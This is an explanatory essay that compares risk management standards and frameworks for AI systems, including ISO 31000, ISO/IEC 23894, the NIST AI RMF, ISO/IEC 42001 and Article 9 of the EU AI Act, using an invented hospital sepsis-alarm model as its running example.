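# Risk assessment frameworks for AI systems: how they are built, which hazards they cover and where they fall short

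## The risk assessment process and its terms

A risk assessment framework is a set of principles, responsibilities and steps that an organisation uses to identify what could go wrong in its work, estimate how likely and how serious each possibility is, and decide what to accept and what to change. Banks, hospitals and chemical plants used such frameworks long before they were applied to artificial intelligence (AI), and AI frameworks take much of their structure and vocabulary from them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the AI risk guidance also known as ISO/IEC 23894, follows a general risk standard clause by clause. The European Union's AI Act, and the draft standard prEN 18228 meant to support it, draw more on product safety rules.

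The general standard for risk management is ISO 31000, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The sixteen-page document, *Risk management* (2018), sets out an approach for any organisation and any type of risk. It has three parts: principles that describe good risk management, a framework of roles and resources inside the organisation, and a process for managing risks.

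The eight principles are so broad that few managers would object to any of them. Risk management should be part of everything the organisation does, follow a structured and comprehensive approach, fit the organisation's circumstances, involve the people with a stake in the outcome, respond to change, use the best available information, allow for human behaviour and culture, and improve with experience. The principle on information is more demanding than the others because it requires the people doing the work to take explicit account of the limits of their information.

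ISO uses "framework" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean the arrangements that make risk management part of how an organisation runs. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and an oversight body such as a board is accountable for overseeing that work. Managers also name "risk owners", individuals with the accountability and authority to manage risk. Without these arrangements, even a correct assessment can have no effect, because nobody with the power to stop a launch has to read it.

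### The steps of the process

Before identifying any risks, the organisation settles the scope (which activity, which decision, over what period, with what exclusions) and the context, meaning the laws, customers, staff, data and systems that surround the activity. It then sets its risk criteria, the standards for judging whether a risk is acceptable. These have to cover practical matters, including how to measure consequences and likelihood and how to account for several risks that occur together. ISO wants the criteria in place at the start, which makes sense because a team that has already seen its results could change the criteria to suit them. But ISO also allows the criteria to be amended later, so the protection depends on the organisation's discipline about when and why it amends them.

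Three steps follow, which together make up risk assessment in ISO's sense.

Risk identification is finding and describing risk sources, events and consequences. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or combined with other things, such as a worn pump, a tired operator or a gap in the data behind a model. An event is an occurrence or a change of circumstances. ISO also counts something expected that does not happen as an event, which matters for warning systems because the dangerous event is often an alarm that fails to sound. Risk identification also has to cover sources outside the organisation's control.

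Risk analysis is working out how likely and how severe the consequences are. ISO prefers the word "likelihood" to "probability" because it covers verbal judgements as well as measured frequencies. The analyst also looks at controls, which are measures that change or maintain a risk, such as a human check or a limit on how customers may use a product. A control may not work as its designers assumed, so the analyst also assesses its effectiveness. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences would be severe. In such cases it advises combining several techniques, which usually gives more insight than using one but does not supply the missing data.

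Risk evaluation means comparing the analysed risk with the criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The result can be a decision to do nothing further, keep the existing controls, analyse the risk more closely, look for ways to treat it, or reconsider the objectives that gave rise to it.

Risk treatment comes after assessment. An organisation can avoid a risk by giving up the activity, remove its source, change its likelihood or consequences, share it through a contract or insurance, or make an informed decision to keep it. It can also increase a risk to pursue an opportunity. The risk that remains after controls are in place is called residual risk, which the organisation records and monitors. Treatment can also create new risks, which go through the same steps.

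Communication and consultation, monitoring and review, and recording and reporting continue throughout the process. Consultation involves people who have relevant knowledge or a stake in the decision, monitoring checks whether the process still works and its results are still valid, and records let others see how the organisation reached its decisions. In practice, as ISO acknowledges, people repeat the steps, though diagrams tend to show them in a line.

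### The standing of ISO 31000 and its companion

ISO 31000 is guidance, and its clauses are recommendations. An organisation can compare its practice with the standard in an audit, but ISO rules out using it for certification and so does not recognise a company's claim to be "ISO 31000 certified". The British Standards Institution, which adopted it as a British Standard, warns at the front of the document that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations.

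ISO is preparing a third edition. It confirmed the 2018 text in 2023 and later marked it for revision. The responsible committee, ISO/TC 262, began its ballot on a committee draft on 7 January 2026, according to the project record for ISO's *Risk management*. The comment period closed on 1 March. In June 2026 ISO still listed the draft at that stage, and it scheduled an online committee meeting for 26 August. A committee draft is an early text that ISO's wider membership has not yet voted on, so the 2018 edition remains in force and the new wording could still change.

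ISO 31000 is easy to confuse with IEC 31010, which has a similar number and a title that also begins with "Risk management". ISO 31000 gives guidelines, including that an organisation should analyse a risk, while IEC 31010 describes techniques for carrying out the assessment. IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. The standard, IEC's *Risk management* (2019), covers 42 techniques in ten groups, from brainstorming to Monte Carlo simulation (running a model many times with random inputs), and sets out their uses and limitations. It is the only work in ISO 31000's bibliography. Jean Cross, the convenor of the expert group that maintains it, called it "a valuable complement to ISO 31000" in ISO's *Understanding risk with newly updated International Standard*. An organisation needs both kinds of document, because it needs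 techniques to carry out the analysis and an agreed process for using the results.

### Two meanings of risk

So far "risk" has had its ISO 31000 meaning, "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect here is a deviation from what the organisation expected, for better or worse. Uncertainty is a lack of information, and ISO (2022) calls it the root source of risk in its vocabulary of risk management. On this definition a product that might sell far better than planned carries risk, as does one that might injure its users. Risk also depends on someone's objectives, so the same event can be a risk to one organisation and of no interest to another.

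Safety engineers define risk differently. *Safety aspects* (2014), generally known as Guide 51, is ISO/IEC's guide for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ...". Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO 31000's term "risk source" covers every hazard, but it also covers many things that are not hazards, such as a swing in exchange rates, which can cause a company heavy losses without hurting anyone.

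In Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on whether people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm.

The two meanings can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A company sells hospitals a model that reads patient records and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At one small hospital, the laboratory changes the codes it uses to report results. The model no longer recognises some of the values and fails to raise an alarm for some patients who need one. The hospital pays €200,000 a year, and the contract limits its claims to one year's fee. If the company loses the customer and refunds the fee, it is €400,000 worse off, which is 0.8% of its yearly revenue of €50 million. A risk manager could defend rating this as a small risk to the company's revenue target.

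The calculation is different for patients and doesn't depend on the size of the contract. The patients exposed are those on wards where staff rely on the alarm, and the hazardous event is the alarm failing to sound. The chance of avoiding harm depends on whether a nurse or doctor notices the signs anyway. If nobody does, the harm is death or lasting injury.

ISO 31000 allows the company to take a broader view. The company could adopt patient safety as an objective, and ISO expects an organisation to consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders when it sets its criteria. A lawsuit by patients or action by a regulator would also give the company more to lose if patients were harmed. Still, under ISO 31000's definition, harm to patients counts only to the extent that it affects an objective somebody has chosen, whereas under Guide 51 it counts whatever the objectives are.

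The difference also affects what an organisation may do about a risk. ISO 31000 accepts risk sharing as a treatment, so the company could insure itself against claims, although this would not make the patients any safer. Guide 51 recognises only measures that eliminate hazards or reduce the risk of harm, and it ranks them: inherently safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. ISO/IEC explain this order by noting that guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

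ISO 31000 and Guide 51 also differ in whose values determine how much risk is acceptable. In ISO 31000, the criteria reflect the organisation's own values, objectives and resources. Guide 51 uses tolerable risk, the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It defines safety as freedom from any risk above that level, so a safe product still carries some risk.

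In their guidance for AI, ISO/IEC warn that these differing definitions often cause confusion. One response is to combine the two traditions openly, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) do in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content, arguing that protecting human life is the main aim for the most capable AI systems. They also replace ISO's term "risk treatment" with "risk mitigation" to exclude options such as transferring or accepting a risk, which do not themselves reduce harm. This seems the right choice for anyone outside the organisation that owns the system. A company deciding whether to enter a market, however, has reason to keep the wider meaning of risk, since Guide 51 does not cover gains.

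The standards also differ in what they call the steps. Guide 51 includes finding the hazards in "risk analysis", whereas ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, treat identification as a separate step. Two teams can therefore both report a finished "risk analysis" when only one of them has looked for hazards.

Guide 51 also defines two kinds of product use. "Intended use" is use that follows the information supplied with the product. EU law has a related term, "intended purpose", which means the use for which the provider supplies a system, including the stated conditions. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. For AI, the term also has to cover the predictable behaviour of other systems connected to the product. Suppliers have to plan for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example,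 if a supplier had tested the sepsis model only on adults but a hospital routinely used it on children, advice against this in the manual would not be enough to exclude that use from the assessment.

### Systems that learn

A learning system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from written rules. A program that sounds an alarm whenever a patient's temperature passes 38 degrees and heart rate passes 90 beats a minute follows a written rule, which a doctor can read and dispute. The sepsis model contains no such rule. Its developers chose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and ran a procedure on past patient records that adjusted the parameters until the outputs matched the recorded diagnoses well enough. ISO's *Machine learning (ML)* similarly describes machines that learn from data without explicit programming.

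Some developers fix a learning system's parameters at release and change them only in a new version, while others let the system adapt as it runs. In either case, the data it receives can change after release. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The new laboratory codes in the invented case are an example.

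Most of the techniques in IEC 31010 began in technical fields, as IEC points out, and their early users had pumps, circuits and chemical processes in mind. Methods with that history tend to make five assumptions about whatever is under assessment:

1. There is a specification to deviate from. Engineers can write down what the system should do, and a failure is a departure from what they wrote.
2. The system divides into parts that analysts can study separately. They work out how the valve fails and how the sensor fails, and then put the results together.
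3. Failure rates are stable. If one relay in ten thousand failed last year, about the same share will fail next year under the same conditions.
4. The system stays the same between reviews. An assessment from January still fits the machine in June unless someone has rebuilt it.
5. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. A cable that holds ten tonnes on the test bench will hold ten tonnes on the crane.

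## Frameworks for organisations: ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A learning system can break all five assumptions. An appendix to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes many of the same problems. According to NIST, training data can become outdated for the setting where a system is used, developers have trouble deciding what to test, and they cannot document any but the simplest systems to the standard of traditional engineering. NIST also expects AI systems to need more frequent maintenance as data and models drift. It considered that existing risk frameworks did not fully cover such risks.

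The frameworks for organisations that build or use AI mainly give advice on whom to consult, what to record, who decides and when to reassess the risk. They offer much less guidance on estimating the risk, and they largely leave the organisation to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 is hard to understand without ISO 31000, whose principles, framework and process it adapts in clauses 4, 5 and 6. ISO and IEC add guidance only where they think AI requires it. The section headed "Integration", for example, contains only one sentence, which refers the reader to ISO 31000.

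ISO/IEC 23894 adds guidance for five of the eight principles in ISO 31000:2018. For "integrated", "structured and comprehensive" and "customized", the table entry is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018." The "inclusive" principle gets the most guidance. ISO/IEC's reason is that AI can affect many people, including some who previously had no stake in the organisation's work. These people can point out risks in how the organisation collects and uses data, help define fairness, and advise on where a human should oversee automated decisions. In the sepsis case, the vendor would want to talk to laboratory staff as well as doctors, because laboratory staff know in advance that their codes are about to change. A vendor that consults only doctors may not hear about the change until alarms have failed.

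The entry for "dynamic" gives three reasons to keep an AI risk assessment up to date: the systems change through learning and refinement, customers' expectations can shift quickly, and so can the law. Under "best available information", ISO/IEC warn that there may be little history to draw on. They advise developers to track how people use their systems, but acknowledge that contracts and intellectual property rights can prevent this. For example, a vendor whose hospital contracts deny it access to patient records cannot count missed alarms. ISO/IEC advise including such restrictions in the risk process, which at least helps prevent people from mistaking a lack of reports for evidence that the system is working well.

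Clause 5 has a similar warning about contracts. If a system keeps learning after delivery, the supplier may no longer be able to meet its guarantees. For example, the system's detection rate may fall below the promised level.

Most of the risk assessment guidance in Clause 6, on the process, is about identification, which takes up about three pages, compared with about one for analysis and less than one for evaluation. Identification has five parts: assets and their value, risk sources, potential events and outcomes, controls, and consequences. The standard's editor, Peter Deussen of Microsoft, went through them shortly before publication in a talk, *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022). He distinguished between assets of the organisation, of individuals and of society.

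For the sepsis vendor, the assets would include the hospital contract, the patients' health and public trust in the hospital. The change of laboratory codes is a risk source, the alarm's failure to sound is the event, and late treatment is a consequence. A nurse's regular check on the patient is a control. Starting with assets is useful in practice because a team that lists patients' health has to work out what could damage it, even if nobody has made patient safety a company objective.

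This only partly solves the problem with ISO 31000's definition of risk. Deussen presented the standard as dealing with risks to the organisation, which considers effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of its risk management. The assessment includes harm to patients, but the vendor still decides how much weight to give it.

In risk analysis, the analyst assesses consequences and likelihood separately. Deussen listed what to consider for consequences, including how critical the impact is, its tangible and intangible effects, and the criteria for combining these into an overall rating. Risk evaluation then compares the results with the risk criteria, as in ISO 31000. The vendor still has to find its own way to estimate how often a change of codes will silence the alarm.

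Three annexes provide reference material. Annex A lists common objectives for AI, such as fairness and maintainability, which a team can consult when it sets its own. Annex B lists common risk sources to consult when identifying risks. Annex C shows by example how the steps of risk management fit an AI system's life cycle, which helps a project manager decide when to do each one.

ISO/IEC 23894 also depends on the second edition of ISO 31000, published in 2018. It cites that edition by date, and under ISO/IEC's rules only the cited edition applies. When ISO publishes a third edition of ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 will still refer to the second until ISO and IEC revise it, and the clauses of the two standards may no longer match.

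The standard suits an organisation that already uses ISO 31000 and wants to add AI to its existing risk register, under the same risk owners. It is less useful to a company that has to prove something to a customer because, as Deussen said, it contains no requirements and provides no basis for certification.

### The NIST framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 law. The framework is free and voluntary, and organisations of any size or sector can use it. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, much as Guide 51 does, but the consequences can be good or bad, as in ISO 31000. NIST recognises harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet, so harm to a patient counts even if the vendor has no objective concerning patients.

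NIST divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers the organisation as a whole, including its policies, roles, training, inventory of AI systems, dealings with suppliers and procedures for retiring systems.
- **Map** establishes the context of a particular system: its purpose, its users, the law that applies, the limits of its knowledge and the people it could help or harm.
- **Measure** covers testing before release, monitoring in use, and checking whether the measurements themselves are any good.
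- **Manage** covers which risks to deal with first, how to respond to them, and what to do when something goes wrong.

NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first and then start with Map, but it allows any order and does not require them to do everything. After Map, the team should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system. This decision is important because a system is much easier to abandon before a lot of work has gone into it. Manage includes a second decision, on whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead.

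The four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result for the organisation to achieve and leaves the method open. Map 1.5 is typical: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It does not specify how to determine a tolerance or what a sensible one would be. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory, which are also voluntary.

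Several subcategories fit the sepsis model well. Under Measure 2.3, the vendor would show how the model performs in conditions similar to those on the wards. Measure 2.6 includes showing that the model can fail safely when it has to operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. Manage 2.4 requires someone to have the responsibility and the means to switch it off. Measure 2.4 covers monitoring a system in use, which ought to reveal the changed laboratory codes.

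These items suit learning systems better than the general steps of ISO 31000 because they allow for systems that behave differently in use than in tests. But they don't set a standard of performance. One vendor might compare alarm rates every day and another once a year, and both could report having done Measure 2.4. Only the first would be likely to notice the problem before it affected many patients.

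NIST gives good advice on risks that nobody knows how to measure. Under Measure 1.1, the team documents them. In the framework's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST adds that failure to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. Without that reminder, a manager could easily take a blank entry in a risk register to mean there is no risk.

The framework is less clear about residual risk. The opening chapter uses ISO's definition, the risk that remains after treatment, while Manage 1.4 defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks. The difference matters when a control works only some of the time. Suppose nurses notice half of the patients for whom the alarm fails. The danger to the other half is residual risk under ISO's definition, but under Manage 1.4 a team could leave that danger out by arguing that it had already mitigated the risk.

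NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It refers organisations to existing law and the rules of their sector, and where there are none, it advises them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It does say that development and deployment should stop when the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring or the system poses catastrophic risks. However, the organisation itself usually judges whether it has reached that point, so how strict this limit is depends on the organisation. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily usable where people have not resolved what level of risk to tolerate.

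In 2023 there was no evidence that following the NIST framework makes AI systems safer, and NIST did not claim to have any. It listed benefits users could expect and left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

The NIST framework suits an organisation that has no established risk process or wants a common vocabulary for its engineers, lawyers and managers. Its 72 subcategories are a lot for a small company, but the company can start with the ones that matter most for its product.

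### Profiles

Because the framework covers every sector, NIST expects users to adapt it by writing profiles. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes several kinds, including use-case profiles, which apply the functions to one setting, such as hiring. A current profile records what an organisation does now, a target profile records what it wants to achieve, and the organisation bases an action plan on the gaps between them. A hospital might find that it has a procedure for approving AI products but nobody who checks them afterwards.

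A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many sectors share. The best-known example is the profile on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, which NIST released in July 2024.

NIST provides no template for any of these. Organisations can therefore write what they need, but their profiles are harder to compare, even though NIST names comparison with other organisations' approaches as one of the benefits.

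On 7 April 2026 NIST announced plans for a profile on critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a profile that would guide operators towards specific practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. These strict requirements include deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output), safe failure, and a gradual rather than sudden loss of performance when conditions get worse. The profile also has to work with old equipment that operators cannot easily replace.

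One of Sheh and Stanley's examples is a plant monitoring system whose operators watch for changes that take it outside the conditions in which engineers verified it. The sepsis vendor needed the same safeguard when the laboratory changed its codes. But the concept note is a plan and a request for contributions on use cases, points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance. It does not yet give operators a procedure to follow.

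### The revision under way

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers version 1.0, with a notice that NIST is revising it but no number or date for the next version. Several websites have announced a version 2.0, but it does not appear on NIST's page. Under NIST's numbering system, a minor revision would be 1.1 and a major one 2.0. NIST had originally planned a formal review, with outside contributions, by 2028.

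Part of the revision has a political origin. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists this among the tasks the plan gave the agency.

The instruction does not match the framework's text very well. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework's subcategory tables do not mention climate change either. The closest item, Measure 2.12, covers the environmental impact of training and managing models.

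Diversity, by contrast, has its own place in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that contains the four functions. One of the six Govern categories gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and Map 1.2 also refers to demographic diversity. NIST justifies these passages partly as a way to find risks, arguing that people with different backgrounds state their assumptions more openly and so notice more problems. Govern 3.1 applies this to disciplines and experience as well as demographics. If NIST deleted the whole item, it would also remove the advice to put, say, a nurse and a statistician on the same team. The instruction does not name fairness or bias, which have their own subcategory.

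Organisations that rely on the framework may have to supplement it if they want to keep protecting against the risks in question, according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The framework is voluntary, so they can keep using the 2023 wording. But a company that refers to the framework in a contract or policy should now name the version.

After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST began replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Its programme page, updated the next day, still listed a contact address for the "AI RMF Team", so people looking for the framework may come across both terms.

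### Matching NIST's functions to ISO/IEC 23894

Companies that work in several countries often want to use one assessment for both frameworks. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches its functions to the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894. These are the main matches:

| NIST function | Corresponding parts of ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership, integration and design of the framework (5.2 to 5.4); its evaluation (5.6) |
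| Map | Scope, context and criteria (6.3); identification of assets, sources, events and consequences (6.4.2); risk analysis (6.4.3) |
| Measure | Risk criteria (6.3.4); identification of controls (6.4.2.5); assessment of consequences and likelihood (6.4.3); risk evaluation (6.4.4); monitoring and review (6.6) |
| Manage | Implementation, evaluation and improvement of the framework (5.5 to 5.7); risk treatment (6.5); monitoring and review (6.6) |

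Govern matches ISO/IEC's organisational arrangements well, and Manage matches risk treatment. Map and Measure fit less neatly, because risk analysis belongs to both. A team records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact under Map, using past incidents and similar sources, and tests the system under Measure. The sepsis vendor could therefore get different estimates of missed alarms from its product managers and its test engineers, and the crosswalk does not help it choose between them. It would be better to make one person responsible for the final figure.

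Risk evaluation is also hard to assign to a single NIST function. The crosswalk puts it under Measure, but the decisions about priorities and whether to proceed are in Manage.

NIST's crosswalk between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 lists no match for the ISO standard's clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, even though all four of the NIST framework's functions include items on consulting or informing people outside the development team. The crosswalk also omits the principles in clause 4. It can help a company find related material, but a company could not use it to show that work for one framework satisfies the other.

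### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Of the three frameworks, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the one a company can be certified against. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Its clauses follow the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already holds those certificates can extend its existing audits and management reviews to AI.

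ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess and treat its AI risks, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation also compares its controls with a reference list in an annex and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it has left others out. An independent certification body then audits the management system. ISO/IEC 23894 can supply the method for the risk assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

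The certificate applies to the management system, within a scope that the company defines, and does not cover the performance of any particular model. An auditor can check that the sepsis vendor assessed its risks and applied its own criteria consistently, but the vendor could do both and still sell a model that misses too many cases. A hospital that receives such a certificate should read the scope and then ask for test results on patients like its own. The certificate does give the hospital some assurance that the vendor has a process for handling complaints and correcting mistakes. It is most useful to companies whose customers ask for it in tenders.

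### Impact assessments

An impact assessment starts with the people a system could affect. NIST treats it as an aid to understanding potential harms in a particular context, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how to do one. Deussen was also an editor of that standard.

An organisation using ISO/IEC 42005 documents the system, its data, its intended uses and its foreseeable misuse. It then identifies who could benefit or suffer, and how. For the sepsis model, this would include patients whose sepsis it misses, patients who receive unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm, and nurses who have to respond to too many alerts. Because the nurses are unlikely to sue, a register of risks to the vendor might leave them out.

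The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has its own method, HUDERIA, for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, engagement with the people affected, the assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for mitigation. Assessors consider how probable a harm is and judge its severity by how serious it is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible.

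HUDERIA supports the Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. The method itself is not binding, and states can meet their obligations in other ways. It is most relevant to public authorities, for example when an agency plans to use AI to decide who receives welfare payments. It could also be useful for the sepsis model if the model appeared to miss more cases in some patient groups than in others.

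### Choosing between them

The sepsis vendor does not need all five documents. If it already manages its other risks under ISO 31000, it could add ISO/IEC 23894 for its risk register and ISO/IEC 42005 for the effects on patients and staff. If it has no risk process, the NIST framework would be a cheaper place to start. I don't expect certification to make the model safer in the short term, so the vendor could wait until hospitals ask for it. Whichever it chooses, it would still have duties under product law, which the draft standard prEN 18228 addresses in the EU.

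| Document | Whose risk | Who uses it | Binding? | Certifiable? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation's, including effects on people and society | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI, especially those already using ISO 31000 | No | No | Assessed risks and a treatment plan within the existing risk process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's, plus impacts on individuals and society | Organisations that need to show customers how they manage AI | No, unless a contract or law requires it | Yes | A management system, a statement of applicability and, after an audit, a certificate |
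| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | That of people, organisations, society and the environment | Organisations of any size or sector | No, unless a contract or law requires it | No | Records for the chosen subcategories and, if wanted, a profile |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | That of individuals, groups and society | Organisations that develop, supply or use AI | No | No | A documented impact assessment |
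| HUDERIA | That of people whose rights are at stake, and of democracy and the rule of law | Mainly public authorities, but also companies | No | No | An impact assessment and a mitigation plan |

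## Frameworks for products: Article 9 of the EU AI Act and the draft standard prEN 18228

Product law, rather than any of those documents, determines whether the sepsis vendor may sell its model in the EU. Before the first sale, the vendor has to show that the model is safe enough for patients it has no contract with.

The AI Act regulates the AI systems it classes as high-risk in the way the EU has regulated toys, lifts and medical devices for decades. The law sets general safety requirements, technical standards fill in the detail, and the manufacturer shows in a "conformity assessment" that it has met the requirements. For riskier products, an independent organisation called a notified body takes part in the assessment. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and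 supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

A system can be high-risk under the amended Act in two ways, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The Annex I route applies if the system is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The sepsis model almost certainly falls under Annex I, because doctors would use its alarms to decide on treatment and EU law treats such software as a medical device.

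The Act defines risk as Guide 51 does, so insurance against lawsuits does nothing to reduce it.

### Article 9 step by step

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up, document and maintain a risk management system, which the Act describes as a "continuous iterative process" over the AI system's whole life. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 9's wording.

The provider begins by identifying and analysing the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. Including fundamental rights is unusual, since traditional product safety rules deal with injury and damage. If the sepsis model missed more cases among patients from one ethnic group, the vendor would have to consider discrimination as well as late treatment. The vendor would also have to consider the change of laboratory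 codes, which is reasonably foreseeable because laboratories often revise their codes.

Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks, both for the intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider cannot narrow the intended purpose through the manual alone, because sales material and technical documentation also count under the Act. If the vendor's brochure offers the model for "every ward" while its manual limits use to adults, the vendor will have trouble arguing that the children's ward was outside the intended purpose. Article 9 separately requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

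The provider also has to evaluate risks revealed by data from the system's use. This gives the sepsis vendor a strong reason to renegotiate any hospital contract that denies it the records it needs to count missed alarms. The Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Then come the measures, in much the same order as in Guide 51:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The sepsis vendor could make the software check every incoming code and alert staff when it meets one it does not know.
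2. It adds controls for risks it cannot eliminate. The vendor could supply the model only to wards where nurses continue their regular checks.
3. It gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The vendor could tell hospitals to report planned code changes a month ahead.

When choosing measures, the provider has to consider what the deployer is likely to know. A technical error message may be enough for a university hospital with its own data team, but a small hospital may have nobody who understands it.

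Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must take measures against foreseeable misuse. They have to evaluate the risks of such misuse, but the point that requires measures refers only to the risks of intended use. A later paragraph, on choosing measures, covers all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, which would include misuse. I think the broader reading is safer for providers to follow.

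Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or technical information. The vendor's duty therefore includes the unrecognised codes, which the vendor can do something about, but largely excludes a shortage of nurses at the hospital, even though the shortage makes every missed alarm more dangerous.

Article 9 requires testing to find the most suitable measures and to show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider has to test before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. For the sepsis model, one threshold would be the share of cases it has to catch. Setting the threshold first stops the vendor from choosing whichever figure the model reached. Tests on last year's records still contain last year's codes, so the vendor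 would have to alter codes in the test data to see how the model responds to a change.

Finally, the residual risk has to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, because risks that seem tolerable individually may not be tolerable together. But Article 9 only requires that the risk "is judged to be acceptable" and doesn't specify who judges it or on what scale. In practice the provider judges first, and a notified body or a regulator may disagree.

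Providers still have to turn these duties into specific checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's high-risk obligations into eleven requirements and attaches checks to them. It distinguishes controls, such as documents and procedures, from tests of how a system behaves. One test is to confirm that the provider has a way to monitor changes in the data and evaluate the system under those changes. In the sepsis case, an assessor should also find out whether the monitoring would detect a change of codes.

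A medical device company already has to manage risk under medical device law, and Article 9 allows it to combine that process with the one the AI Act requires. For Annex I products, the amended Act also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where a product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, so the sepsis vendor cannot yet know exactly which parts of Article 9 will apply to it in full.

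### When the duties apply

Guides written before July 2026 usually give dates that are no longer correct. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties:

| Group | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

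Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. The new dates are fixed, so they will hold even if the standards are late again.

The regulation treats systems already on the market more leniently. If the sepsis vendor lawfully sells its first unit before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies an incentive to launch early and then avoid changing the design, which is bad for a product that may need retraining. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new laboratory codes counts as a significant design change.

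A further date, 2 August 2030, applies to systems intended for public authorities. It appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so the more natural reading is that it ends their exemption and that new systems have to meet the ordinary dates. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* instead presents it as an extended deadline for all systems intended for public authorities.

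Machinery no longer follows this timetable. Parliament and the Council moved it to a part of Annex I where Article 9 does not apply directly, and told the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The draft standard prEN 18228

A provider can try to meet Article 9 in its own way, but following a harmonised standard is easier. The European Commission reviews a finished European standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard then gives a "presumption of conformity". A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why.

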